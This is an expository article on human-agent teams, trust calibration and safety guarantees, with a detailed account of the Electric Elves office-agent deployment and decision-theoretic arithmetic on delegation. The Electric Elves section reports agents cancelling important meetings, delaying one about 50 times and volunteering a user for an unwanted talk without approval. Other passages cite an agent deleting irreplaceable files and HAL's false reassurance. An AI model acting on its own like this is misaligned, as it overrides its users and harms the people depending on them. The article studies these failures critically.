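# Human-agent teams and guarantees of agent performance

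## What is a human-agent team, and what does it mean to trust one?

A human-agent team is a group of people and partly autonomous programs or robots that depend on each other to complete a shared task. Researchers also use "human-AI team" and "human-autonomy team" to mean much the same thing. The smallest such team has one person and one program. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) describes a larger one that flies reconnaissance missions with a human pilot, a human photographer and a software navigator, who cannot swap jobs. Since the 1990s, designers of these teams have argued that people will hand over important tasks only if they are given guarantees about how the agents will behave. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "trust" and "guarantee" mean, and researchers have not always used these words in the same way.

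An agent is a program or robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. In *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways to inform people's trust in machines, Israelsen and Ahmed (2017) apply the term to machines ranging from a simple assembly-line robot to HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Many agents now in use are LLM agents, in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, makes the decisions and can use tools such as a web browser or a payment service.

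### Tools, supervised machines and teammates

Suppose a traveller has to be in another city by noon on Thursday. A timetable website is a tool that does nothing except show trains when she types in a date. A booking program that fills in the forms but stops for her approval before every step is a machine under constant supervision. It saves her some typing but very little attention. Supervision here means a person watching, approving, correcting or stopping what an agent does.

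Now suppose she gives an agent the deadline, a budget and permission to pay. The agent picks a train, finds on Thursday morning that the railway has cancelled it, buys a seat on another and messages her that she will arrive at 11:40. She tells the agent that the meeting has moved across town, which it had no way of finding out. They are a team because each now needs something from the other.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which presents a method for building robots that work with people, explains this mutual need with a guide dog. A blind person needs the dog's sight. Once the dog is leading, the person also needs to be able to control where it goes. Johnson and colleagues separate hard dependencies, without which the task fails, from soft ones, which merely help. Saying "I'm running late" is an example of a soft dependency, and so is the 11:40 message. In their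 experience, great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a human-agent team. When Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams, the largest group, about a third of the studies, had one program recommending an answer and one person making the decision, and either could have done the task alone. The program in that arrangement is closer to an adviser than a partner. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) excludes studies in which people were just using an AI-supported tool. *Out of sync* (2026) goes further and argues that much so-called collaboration with AI is really consultation, delegation or instruction. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* is among the most demanding, reserving "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration and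 also requiring social bonding.

Requiring bonding seems too strict, since software can strand a traveller who feels no bond with it. But the looseness of the term causes a practical problem. It covers very different teams, and Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer freely between them. Their doubt is fair, because how people treat a recommendation they can reject may be a poor guide to how they treat an agent that has already spent their money.

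When the traveller gave her agent a budget and permission to pay, she was delegating. Delegation means giving an agent a task and some authority to decide how to do it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress that this is more than dividing a job into parts, because it also transfers authority and responsibility, and somebody has to answer for the outcome. The authority normally has limits. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, a user named Alice allows an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. She can revoke the permission before it expires, and she remains the accountable owner throughout.

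The risk of delegating depends on the task. Of the eleven task characteristics that Tomašev and colleagues list, the most important here are criticality (how bad a failure would be), verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility. Sending an email, for example, is harder to undo than drafting one. Delegation requires hardly any trust when the result is easy to check, as with a mathematical proof.

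Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that a person who delegates wants to know whether the agent can do the job within the goals and limits she has set. She does not want to follow every step of its reasoning, since that would defeat the purpose of delegating. Her question is about the agent's future behaviour, and a guarantee would be one way to answer it.

### Observable, predictable, directable

Johnson and colleagues require an artificial team member to be observable, predictable and directable. It is observable if others can see the relevant facts about its state and about what it knows of the task, predictable if they can foresee its actions well enough to plan around them, and directable if they can change what it is doing. The traveller's agent would meet all three requirements if she could look up the current booking at any time, knew the agent would never book her on a night bus, and could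 tell it to stop.

The requirements also apply to the people, so the agent must be able to read their signals, anticipate what they will do and influence them, even if only by warning them. Johnson and colleagues want designers to meet each requirement only as far as the task needs, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) named observability and directability as the two properties that designers must build in from the start. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) drew four conditions from the way people coordinate with one another. The participants agree, often tacitly, to work together, which the paper calls a Basic Compact. They can predict each other, they can direct each other, and they maintain common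 ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share and keep repairing as they go.

Klein and colleagues derived ten challenges for machines from these conditions. Johnson's group, which included two of the same people, later combined most of the ten into three requirements. One of these, observability, covers both revealing one's status and interpreting other people's signals.

An example from aviation shows why the requirements depend on one another. When ice on a wing makes the lift uneven, the automation can compensate without any sign to the crew. According to Klein and colleagues, the crew may learn of the trouble only when the automation nears its limits, and then take over too late or unprepared. The controls work throughout, so the pilots could direct the aircraft earlier, but they have no reason to because they cannot observe the problem.

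Klein and colleagues remark that people will quickly hand tasks to simple mechanisms whose workings they can see, but are usually reluctant to trust complex agents to the same degree. They add that making an agent more adaptable can make it less predictable. So the adaptability that makes an agent worth delegating to may also discourage people from delegating to it. An agent can also be predictable without being good at its job, for example by always booking the slowest train. Reliability is a separate property, which is how dependably an agent does what it should across repeated runs and changed conditions.

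Klein and colleagues recommend policies for agents that people cannot fully predict. Policies are rules that limit what an agent may do, and they require neither changes to its code nor its cooperation. People can tighten or loosen these rules as they learn how competent the agent is. In a related arrangement, adjustable autonomy, the authority to decide moves between agent and person during the task.

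In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into a Basic Compact as people do. According to *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), researchers still dispute whether meeting the requirements would make an AI system a teammate. It may be better to read the requirements as conditions for working safely with an agent than as a test of whether it is a teammate.

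### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on an agent when they would lose something if it failed. Reliance is the act of using the agent or accepting its work, however the person feels about it. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the agent that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does.

Suppose the booking agent gets 98 of every 100 trips right. That accuracy is part of its trustworthiness, whether or not the traveller knows about it. Her trust is her willingness to let it handle her journey to a job interview. She relies on it when she gives it her card details and goes to bed.

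Trust in an agent and use of it can easily diverge. She may think the agent mediocre and use it anyway, because it is midnight and the ticket office is shut. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) quotes students in this position, who called AI "terrible at math" but also, at two in the morning, "my only option". In *Trust in automation*, the standard review of the subject, Lee and See (2004) point out that operators may also trust a system but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it is worth.

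Researchers define trust in many ways, and disagree over whether it is an attitude or an intention. When Lee and See wrote, the most widely used definition treated it as an intention: the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) still draws on this definition for agents that write software. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Beliefs shape this attitude, which shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour if time and workload allow. In both accounts, trust comes before reliance but does not guarantee it.

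Philosophers tend to define trust more strictly than engineers do. The common view, set out in *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), is that trust is reliance plus some extra factor. People rely on a shelf to hold their books, but nobody feels betrayed when it falls. Simion and Kelp argued in 2023 that an artefact's function gives it something like obligations, so it can be trustworthy by fulfilling them. *Honesty and Its Limits* questions whether a tool can have commitments of that kind. Engineers have mostly used a weaker definition, in which reliance counts as trust if the person has something to lose.

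Lee and See name three grounds for trusting automation. Performance is what the system does and has done, including its record on similar tasks. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. For example, a booking agent that checks live departures deserves more trust than one that uses last month's timetable. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended the present use. An agent built to fill one railway's seats may have a good record and sound methods but still be the wrong choice for someone who wants the cheapest ticket.

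People infer one reason for trusting from another, as when a long good record persuades them that the methods must be sound. Trust based on only one reason is fragile, and Lee and See conclude from research on human relationships that trust in someone's motives is sturdier than trust in their record alone. With software, the relevant motives are largely those of the designers, and users can seldom examine them closely.

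Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how well the agent performs. Overtrust is more trust than the agent's abilities justify, and distrust is less. Lee and See add the concepts of resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, so it is poor if a far better agent gets only slightly more trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right function at the right moment. The traveller might sensibly trust her agent with trains but not ferries, and on ordinary days but not during a strike.

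*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a further condition from the automation literature, that a person must trust the system because it is trustworthy. Someone who trusts a good agent because it has a pleasant voice does not meet this condition, since their trust is correct only by luck.

Even well-calibrated trust does not ensure a good result. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine perform well and badly on the same cases. It also notes that a person may reasonably hand a task to a system that does it worse than they would, so that they can attend to something more important.

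The usual terms for inappropriate reliance on automation, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, often because of false alarms. The review also describes abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without proper regard for the people who will have to work with the result.

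Lee and See give real cases of misuse and disuse. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Overtrust tends to produce misuse and distrust tends to produce disuse, but not always. The traveller at midnight, for example, can rely too much on an agent she does not trust.

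### Guarantees and assurances

A guarantee is a statement about an agent's behaviour that holds under stated conditions and is supported by proof, enforcement or statistics. An assurance is anything a person sees or hears that informs their trust in an agent, whether or not a guarantee supports it.

Israelsen and Ahmed draw nearly the same distinction. Their "hard assurances" are structured evidence that a system works as its designers specified. Engineers use this evidence for certification, but it often means little to users. "Soft assurances" are properties or behaviours of the agent that raise or lower a user's trust, such as a displayed confidence score or an explanation. An assurance can lack any supporting evidence, as when HAL 9000, the source of their survey's title, tells the surviving astronaut that everything is going to be all right after killing the rest of the crew. Conversely,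 a proof in a certification file can make an agent safer without changing its users' trust.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program or plan meets a written specification, for instance that the booking agent never pays for two seats at the same hour. Enforcement uses a mechanism outside the agent to block forbidden actions, as a bank does when it declines any payment above a card's limit. Statistics can estimate how often the agent fails from a large enough record of runs, provided that new tasks resemble the recorded ones.

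Many guarantees concern a safety constraint, a rule that forbids or requires certain actions or outcomes whatever else the agent is trying to achieve. The card limit, for example, holds however badly the agent reasons, but it does not stop the agent from buying a ticket to the wrong city if the fare is within the limit.

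## What went wrong when a team of agents was given real authority?

In June 2000 a research group at the University of Southern California gave software agents authority over some of its office tasks. Every member had a personal agent, called Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk and order lunch. The group called the system Electric Elves. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* how the first version failed and how they rebuilt it. All three also used the system, so some of the early mistakes affected the people who had designed the agents.

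When a Friday moved a meeting, it notified the other Fridays, which notified their users, and nobody had to approve the change. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001), the engineering school's own account, describes a case where this worked well. Milind Tambe, who led the group, had gone to the airport to collect a visitor and was stuck in traffic. His agent tracked his position by GPS, determined that he could not get back in time for a meeting, and postponed it without any action from him. DARPA, the US military research agency that funded the project, was interested in using such agents to keep track of soldiers and sailors.

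A Friday usually had much less information than that, often only a rough estimate of where its user was and what they meant to do. The user could have told it, but constant questions would have been disruptive, and the user's colleagues might be sitting in a meeting room while the agent waited for an answer. According to Scerri and colleagues, earlier research on adjustable autonomy had mostly dealt with one agent and one user, and had commonly assumed that anyone the agent asked would answer promptly.

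*Electric Elves*, a retrospective by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), reports that almost a dozen of these agents ran continuously for seven months. The researchers had set out to study how agents coordinate with one another. They had not expected that how much an agent should decide alone would become a research problem, or that privacy and office manners would cause trouble. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms caused by AI systems, now lists the project as Incident 44.

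### The first design and its four failures

The first Fridays learned from their users' answers. Whenever a decision came up, the agent recorded roughly a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make decisions of that kind alone in future. A standard learning program used these records to build two decision trees, which are sets of branching questions that end in an action. One tree determined what the agent would do, and the other whether it would act alone or ask. An earlier meeting scheduler had used the same learning method successfully, and the first tests went well.

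The group then noticed that an agent that had learned to ask its user would wait indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues sat waiting in the meeting room because the absent user's agent, Friday, had not yet received a reply. The designers added a five-minute time-out, after which the agent acted on its own. This helped, and the group began to run the system around the clock. Scerri and colleagues report that four "dramatic failures" followed.

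- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the director of his division. It had over-generalised, applying a pattern from its training examples to a case that the pattern did not fit.
- David Pynadath's agent cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting. He had not replied within five minutes, so the time-out forced the agent to choose, and it chose wrongly.
- One agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
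- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give. It had over-generalised from a few examples, and acted on the result when the time-out expired.

The learning method was partly to blame, since it had only a dozen facts and a handful of examples to work with. Scerri and colleagues concede that the trees might eventually have learned to handle all the special cases, but only with a very large amount of training data. It isn't clear that more examples would have prevented the repeated delays. Each five-minute delay was reasonable considering only the next five minutes, but nothing in the design kept track of the total, which reached about four hours.

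The time-out had a different flaw. After five minutes it returned the decision to the agent, whatever the decision was and whether or not the agent was fit to make it. The agent had asked because its second tree classed the case as one for the user. Under the design, the user's silence counted as permission, although five minutes of silence did not improve the agent's judgement. The design also handled a five-minute delay and an outright cancellation the same way, although a delay is a small annoyance and a cancellation may offend the director.

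In Johnson and colleagues' terms, these agents were directable only while the user was paying attention. Pynadath could have stopped the cancellation by answering, but the agent was most likely to act alone when he was least able to answer.

### Planning who decides, and for how long

In the old design, the agent either made the decision or handed it over, and it had no further plan apart from the time-out. Scerri and colleagues replaced this with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps planned in advance. Some steps give the decision to a person or an agent. Others change the team's arrangements to allow more time for the decision, usually by delaying the meeting.

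They write these strategies in a shorthand, where H means the decision is with the human, A means it is with the agent, and D means the agent takes an action to allow more time for the decision. H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide", which is the time-out strategy that failed. HDHA means "ask the human, delay the meeting, ask again, then let the agent decide". The sequence stops as soon as someone decides.

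To choose between strategies, the agent calculates the expected utility of each, meaning the average value it would produce if the same situation came up many times:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt, taken over all times t from zero onwards.

P(t) is the chance that whoever has control makes the decision at time t. In the first few minutes, it is high for a user at a desk and low for a user on the road. Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so even a small chance of a very serious mistake lowers it. W(t) is the harm to the team from having had no decision until then. For each moment at which a decision might arrive, the formula subtracts W(t) from Q(t) and multiplies the result by P(t), then adds up the results.

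When control changes hands, the sum splits into parts. For H(5)A, the first part covers the first five minutes and uses the user's chance of replying and decision quality. The second part is the probability that the user has not replied by then, multiplied by the quality of the agent's decision after subtracting a penalty for waiting five minutes.

An action to buy time has a price, C, which the team pays at once, and it gains a number of minutes, v. If the agent delays a meeting by 15 minutes, the waiting cost from then on builds up as it would have done 15 minutes earlier, when nobody was yet sitting in the room. For a delay at time d, the value of a decision made at a later time t is

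Q(t) − W(d) − [W(t − v) − W(d − v)] − C.

W(d) is the cost that had already built up before the delay, and the square bracket is the cost that accumulates after it.

### A worked example

Suppose a user's decision about a meeting is worth 10, the agent's is worth 4, and each minute without a decision reduces the value to the group by 1. The user has a 0.6 probability of replying within five minutes, and those replies take two minutes on average.

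If the agent acts at once, nobody waits and the result is 4. If it follows H(5)A, then six times in ten it gets a decision worth 10 after two minutes of waiting, and four times in ten it ends up making its own decision after five:

0.6 × (10 − 2) + 0.4 × (4 − 5) = 4.8 − 0.4 = 4.4.

Asking is only slightly better than acting alone, because waiting cancels most of the benefit of the user's better judgement. If the chance of a reply were 0.5 instead of 0.6, H(5)A would give 3.5, and the agent would do better not to ask.

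Now let the agent pay 1 at the start for a delay that removes the waiting cost altogether:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 6.6.

The whole gain comes from not making anyone wait while the agent asks the user. The user is no more likely to reply than before, and the agent's judgement is no better.

The same arithmetic shows why it was a mistake for the first Fridays to use the same time-out for every meeting. A time-out that is harmless when the agent's judgement is nearly as good as the user's can do serious harm when the agent's judgement is much worse. Suppose the agent's own decision is worth −10, because it may well cancel something important. H(5)A is then worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (−15), or −1.2. If the agent instead delays the meeting and can wait until the chance of a reply reaches 0.95, the result is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) − 1, or 8.

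### When the agent should take the decision back

Scerri and colleagues derive when an agent should take control back from a person who has not answered. It should do so once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of having the person decide rather than the agent.

If each minute of waiting does the same harm, and the user is equally likely to reply in any minute, the case for waiting never gets weaker, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely. The worked example is close to this. Its figures roughly fit a user who takes five and a half minutes on average to reply if the agent never gives up. Waiting without limit would give about 4.5, slightly more than the time-out.

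Meetings are different because each extra minute of waiting does more harm than the last. Keeping a full room waiting for twenty minutes is much worse than keeping one person waiting for two. Scerri and colleagues therefore assumed that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, and estimated the other quantities from their own office. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstation, an hour to answer one on a handheld Palm computer, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. A user's decision was worth between about one and ten times as much as the agent's.

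They used these estimates to calculate the value of four strategies for a small meeting in which the user took an active part and a large one in which the user mostly listened. The units are arbitrary, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Meeting and user's location | Agent acts at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then agent acts | Ask, delay, then agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
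| Small, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, user away from department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large, user in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, user away from department | 14.6 | −200,000 trillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The huge negative numbers result from the exponential assumption, so their size can't be taken literally, but the ranking is plausible. Leaving the decision with the human for as long as it takes is the worst choice in every row, even though it sounds cautious, because the harm falls on other people. For the large meeting with the user away, asking is no better than acting at once, and adding a delay to asking makes things worse.

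Delaying to give a user more time to reply helps only in some cases. It helps most when the user is neither very unlikely to reply nor about to reply anyway. In the first case the delay causes disruption and the agent still gets no answer, and in the second the agent didn't need the delay. The right number of delays also varies, since the third postponement of a meeting annoys people more than the first. Scerri and colleagues conclude that no strategy is best in every case, and that an agent that always uses the same one will sometimes fail badly.

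The agents used a Markov decision process to choose strategies as circumstances changed. This standard planning method calculates the best action for every situation from the actions available, the probability of each outcome and a score for the results. The meeting planner distinguished 2,800 situations for each meeting, based on factors such as the time left, the user's location and whether the meeting had already moved. An agent could consult a user at their desk, wait while the user left the building, and then delay the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority.

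The new design gave each of the earlier failures a low score. A wrong cancellation carried a large penalty, so the agent would ask the user before cancelling. One long delay scored better than several short ones. When the agent's judgement was poor, it could gain time and ask again, whereas the old design would have forced it to act.

### Seven months of use

Ten people used the rebuilt system heavily between June and December 2000, with five to ten Friday agents usually running at once. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of the meetings moved, counting regular meetings cancelled because of travel. The agents usually made at least half of these changes on their own, and people made the rest.

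The group also used the agents to choose speakers for its research meetings. Each Friday agent bid on its user's behalf, stating whether the user was able and willing to speak. The agents settled five of seven auctions without help, and a person settled the other two in unusual circumstances, such as a guest's first visit. In one of the five, the agents chose a user whose bid listed him as willing but not able to speak.

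According to Scerri and colleagues, the agents never repeated the four failures after the change. Most of their remaining mistakes were minor, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Emails saying that someone would be late almost disappeared. Users ordered lunch through their agents so often that the owner of a local Subway restaurant wondered about marketing to computers.

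This is encouraging, but the designers were reporting on their own system, in an office where they were among the users. They do not say how often the old version failed, so its failure rate can't be compared with the new one's, and they admit that users' subjective feedback makes it hard to tell whether a decision was the best available. They also assumed that any user who replied to the planner was right, so that one who asked for 15 more minutes would arrive 15 minutes later.

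The system caused problems that the formula left out. Users felt they had less privacy because the agents posted their locations on a web page, and using credit card numbers to order lunch raised security concerns. Although the agents were supposed to adapt to the users, some people began arriving a minute or two early for meetings in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

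Scerri and colleagues also checked the deployed planner against their simpler formula. It chose the strategies that the formula favoured, except that it often added delays at the start of a sequence. The exception is quite large, since in four of the six combinations of meeting and location that they list, the planner delayed the meeting twice before asking the user anything. They explain that the formula is an abstraction and that the planner used the delays to reduce its uncertainty, but someone who had studied only the formula would not have expected them.

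The theory was more useful for the auctions. Their costs and pattern of bids hardly changed from week to week, so according to the theory a single strategy should be enough. The group replaced the planner with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then let the agent choose. On records of three past auctions, the short program closed the bidding at about the same time as the planner, with 26, 20 and 23 per cent of the available time left, compared with the planner's 25, 14 and 29 per cent.

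Two further tests covered settings beyond the office. In one, Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, with different abilities and reply times, and found the best strategy for each group. In 70 per cent of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. It was usually enough to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and leave it there when waiting did very little harm. If waiting did a great deal of harm, the best plan was usually to give that person a brief chance to decide and then act.

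In the other test, they applied the formula to an experiment by Goodrich and colleagues (2001), in which an operator neglected remotely controlled robots to varying degrees. Neglect reduced performance less in robots with more autonomy, and the formula produced curves of the same general shape. But Scerri and colleagues chose the values for decision quality after seeing the experiment, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance.

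### More expensive delays do not always mean more questions

Scerri and colleagues tested whether an agent would consult its user more as delays became more harmful, as one might expect when more is at stake. They varied the penalty that the planner attached to moving a meeting and counted the situations in which the agent would ask.

As delays became more harmful, the agent asked more questions at first and then fewer. It acted alone when a mistaken delay would do little harm. It also acted alone when delays were very harmful, because moving the meeting was then clearly wrong, and it more often told the team that its user would not attend. It asked most in the middle range, where the right answer was unclear. Scerri and colleagues believed that nobody had reported this pattern before.

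They found the same rise and fall when they varied how much harm came from keeping colleagues waiting, for a slightly different reason. When waiting did little harm, the agent's own decisions were good enough. When waiting did a lot of harm, the agent could not risk asking somebody who might not reply, so it acted alone even though its judgement was poor. This seems the more worrying of the two results, because the agent was making decisions it was bad at when a mistake would do the most harm.

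Small errors in the settings actually used would have had little effect on the planner's behaviour. But when Scerri and colleagues varied the value of holding a meeting without the user, the behaviour changed sharply in places, and they warn that in other applications a small error in the numbers could matter a good deal.

### Why users still asked for limits

After the repair the agents made reasonable decisions, and most users felt comfortable with them. But some users wanted to be sure that the agent would hand them the decision in particular circumstances. Others wanted to rule out certain actions. Several told their agents never to move a meeting to lunchtime.

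Part of the reason was that users knew things about themselves that the designers did not. A user might know that they always answer when they are in their office at the time of a meeting, so the agent never needs to act alone then. Few people could express this as a probability of reply or a term in a scoring function. The agent might eventually learn it from experience, but that could take a very large number of decisions, and the user would have to put up with its mistakes in the meantime.

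Users could not reliably get what they wanted by adjusting the costs, either. A person who wanted more say might tell the agent that delays were very costly, but once the stated cost passed a certain point, the agent would ask less often. An explicit instruction such as "Always ask me before you do this" has the same effect whatever the costs are.

A bad score did not rule an action out, because the planner would accept any action if the alternatives scored worse. In the tests, the penalty for delaying the same meeting a third time was normally much too high, but the delay became worthwhile once the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting was high enough. The designers evidently did not want to rely on this weighing alone. To prevent another run of 50 postponements, they also gave a fourth delay an infinite penalty, which made it impossible.

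Scerri and colleagues therefore let users write safety constraints and changed the planning algorithm to look for the best strategy within them. One user's rule forbade the agent to act alone five minutes before a meeting if it had already told colleagues whether the user was coming. Together, the users wrote ten different rules, which removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the version of the planner used for this test. In the remaining situations, the average number of permitted actions fell from about 3.3 to 2.5.

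Each user supplied fewer than ten rules, and the agents still had plenty to decide. The rules could also bring back delays like those the earliest Fridays caused before they had a time-out. If a user forbids the agent to act alone and then fails to answer, colleagues are left waiting for as long as the rule applies.

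## Is it rational to delegate an important task without a guarantee?

The users of Electric Elves wanted limits even on agents that were making reasonable decisions. Two of the system's designers argued more generally that people who deal with agents want guarantees of safety, possibly stricter than any the agent's own planning would produce. They were responding to a stronger claim by Weld and Etzioni, in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), that society will reject autonomous agents unless there is some credible way to make them safe.

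Weld and Etzioni took their title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Their own examples are more mundane cases of agents that follow orders but do far more harm than the finished job is worth. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

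The argument behind these claims has three premises:

1. An important task is one in which failure would be very costly.
2. A sensible person delegates such a task only if there is an acceptable limit on the loss she can expect.
3. Only a guarantee provides that limit.

If all three are true, no sensible person delegates an important task without a guarantee. Simple arithmetic supports the idea that high stakes require a very reliable agent, but casts doubt on the claim that a guarantee is necessary.

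### How reliable does the agent need to be?

Suppose that success is worth V to the person delegating and failure costs her L. Doing the task herself is worth w, after allowing for her effort and her own mistakes. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than w when

p > (w + L) / (V + L).

Let V be 100 and w be 60. If the loss from failure is 100, the agent has to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. If the loss is 10,000, it has to succeed more than 99.6 per cent of the time. An agent that succeeds 99 times in 100 is a good choice for the low-stakes task, where delegating is worth 98 on average, but a bad choice for the high-stakes one, where delegating is worth −1.

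The required success rate is still short of certainty, though, and the delegator can lower it without improving the agent at all.

| Arrangement | Success rate the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Failure costs 10,000 | 0.996 |
| Failure costs 10,000, but a check costing 10 catches 90% of failures before they do harm | 0.973 |
| Something limits the cost of any failure to 100 | 0.80 |
| She can undo any failure at no cost | 0.60 |

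The check reduces the average harm from a failure from 10,000 to 1,000. If she gains nothing when she catches a failure, delegating is worth 100p − 1,000(1 − p) − 10, which exceeds 60 once p passes 0.973. She can now tolerate about 27 failures per thousand tasks instead of 4. A limit on damage lowers the required reliability much further. If no failure can cause more than 100 in harm, the agent needs to be only as reliable as it would for a low-stakes task.

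Being able to undo a failure helps most of all, and in some settings it is often possible. Weld and Etzioni observe that software agents can usually clean up after themselves easily because most of their actions are reversible. For example, an agent that uncompresses a file to search it can compress it again. They say kitchens are also usually easy to clean up, and point out that people have often made their surroundings easier to tidy, for instance by installing dishwashers. Deleting the only copy of a file is dangerous because, unlike most of a software agent's actions, it can't be undone.

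For the task with 10,000 at stake, delegating and checking is worthwhile only if the agent's success rate is between 97.3 and about 99.9 per cent. Below that range, the person should do the work herself, and above it, the check costs more than the harm it prevents. If the check cost 40, it would never be worthwhile, because 40 is the most she can gain by delegating. Tomašev and colleagues expect something similar for some high-consequence tasks, where the cost of rigorous monitoring could make a human delegate cheaper than an AI one.

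The figure of 60 for doing the task herself also assumes that, with 10,000 at stake, she fails fewer than four times in a thousand. Suppose she fails once in a hundred, and her effort counts as a loss of 40. Doing the task herself is then worth 99 − 100 − 40, or −41. If somebody has to do it, the agent now needs a success rate of only 98.6 per cent, slightly lower than her own, because it saves her the effort. It makes little sense to demand near-perfection from an agent if the task would otherwise go to a tired person who makes more mistakes.

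### Who bears the loss?

In the formula, L is the loss to whoever makes the decision. A manager who would bear only 100 of a 10,000 loss gains by delegating to an agent that succeeds 81 per cent of the time, even though the agent would need to succeed 99.6 per cent of the time for delegation to be worthwhile for everyone taken together.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this problem with a worker and an institution. The worker decides whether to delegate a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into checking the result. The institution sees only the outcome. The model has the same three regions: doing the work oneself, delegating with checks, and delegating without them. For a given amount of checking, the value of delegating changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so it is best to delegate all of the work or none of it. A tiny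 difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can therefore move them from one region to another.

In an illustration by Huang and colleagues, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, and failure subtracts 6 and 12. Suppose a worker is too poor at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worth the effort. The effort of doing the task by hand subtracts 3 from this worker's payoff and 0.3 times that from the institution's. Working by hand gives the worker 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 3, or 1.5, while unchecked delegation gives 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6, or 3.1. So the worker delegates, and the value to the institution falls from 6.6 to 4.9, even though the worker reasons correctly and does not overestimate the AI. Huang and colleagues also find that a better AI can lower the value that the institution gets from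 some workers, because it leads them to delegate too much.

This changes how one should read the limit of 100 in the table. A card limit prevents any loss above the limit, but an arrangement that only excuses the delegator from paying shifts that loss to someone else. The drivers on the highway would suffer from the oil slick no matter how much the robot's owner stood to lose. So society could reasonably reject an agent even if it were rational for each owner to use it.

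### When the success rate is uncertain

People seldom know an agent's success rate exactly, but for a single task this need not matter. If success gains 100 and failure loses 10,000, delegating to an agent known to succeed 99.7 per cent of the time has an expected value of 69.7. The expected value is the same if the agent's success rate is equally likely to be 99.5 or 99.9 per cent, because the average is still 99.7 per cent.

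Even a small chance that the agent is much worse than it appears can make delegating irrational. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that it succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it succeeds only 90 per cent of the time on this kind of task. Her average estimate is 99.4 per cent, which is too low to justify delegating. Delegating is worth about 40, so she should do the task herself, even though she is nearly certain that the agent is good enough.

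If she could find out beforehand which kind of agent she had, she would delegate only to the good one, for an average of 88.4. That is 28.4 more than doing everything herself, so finding out is worth at most 28.4 for one task. It could be worth far more for a long series of similar tasks. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) similarly say in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that a person has enough evidence about a delegate when more would not improve the decision enough to justify gathering it.

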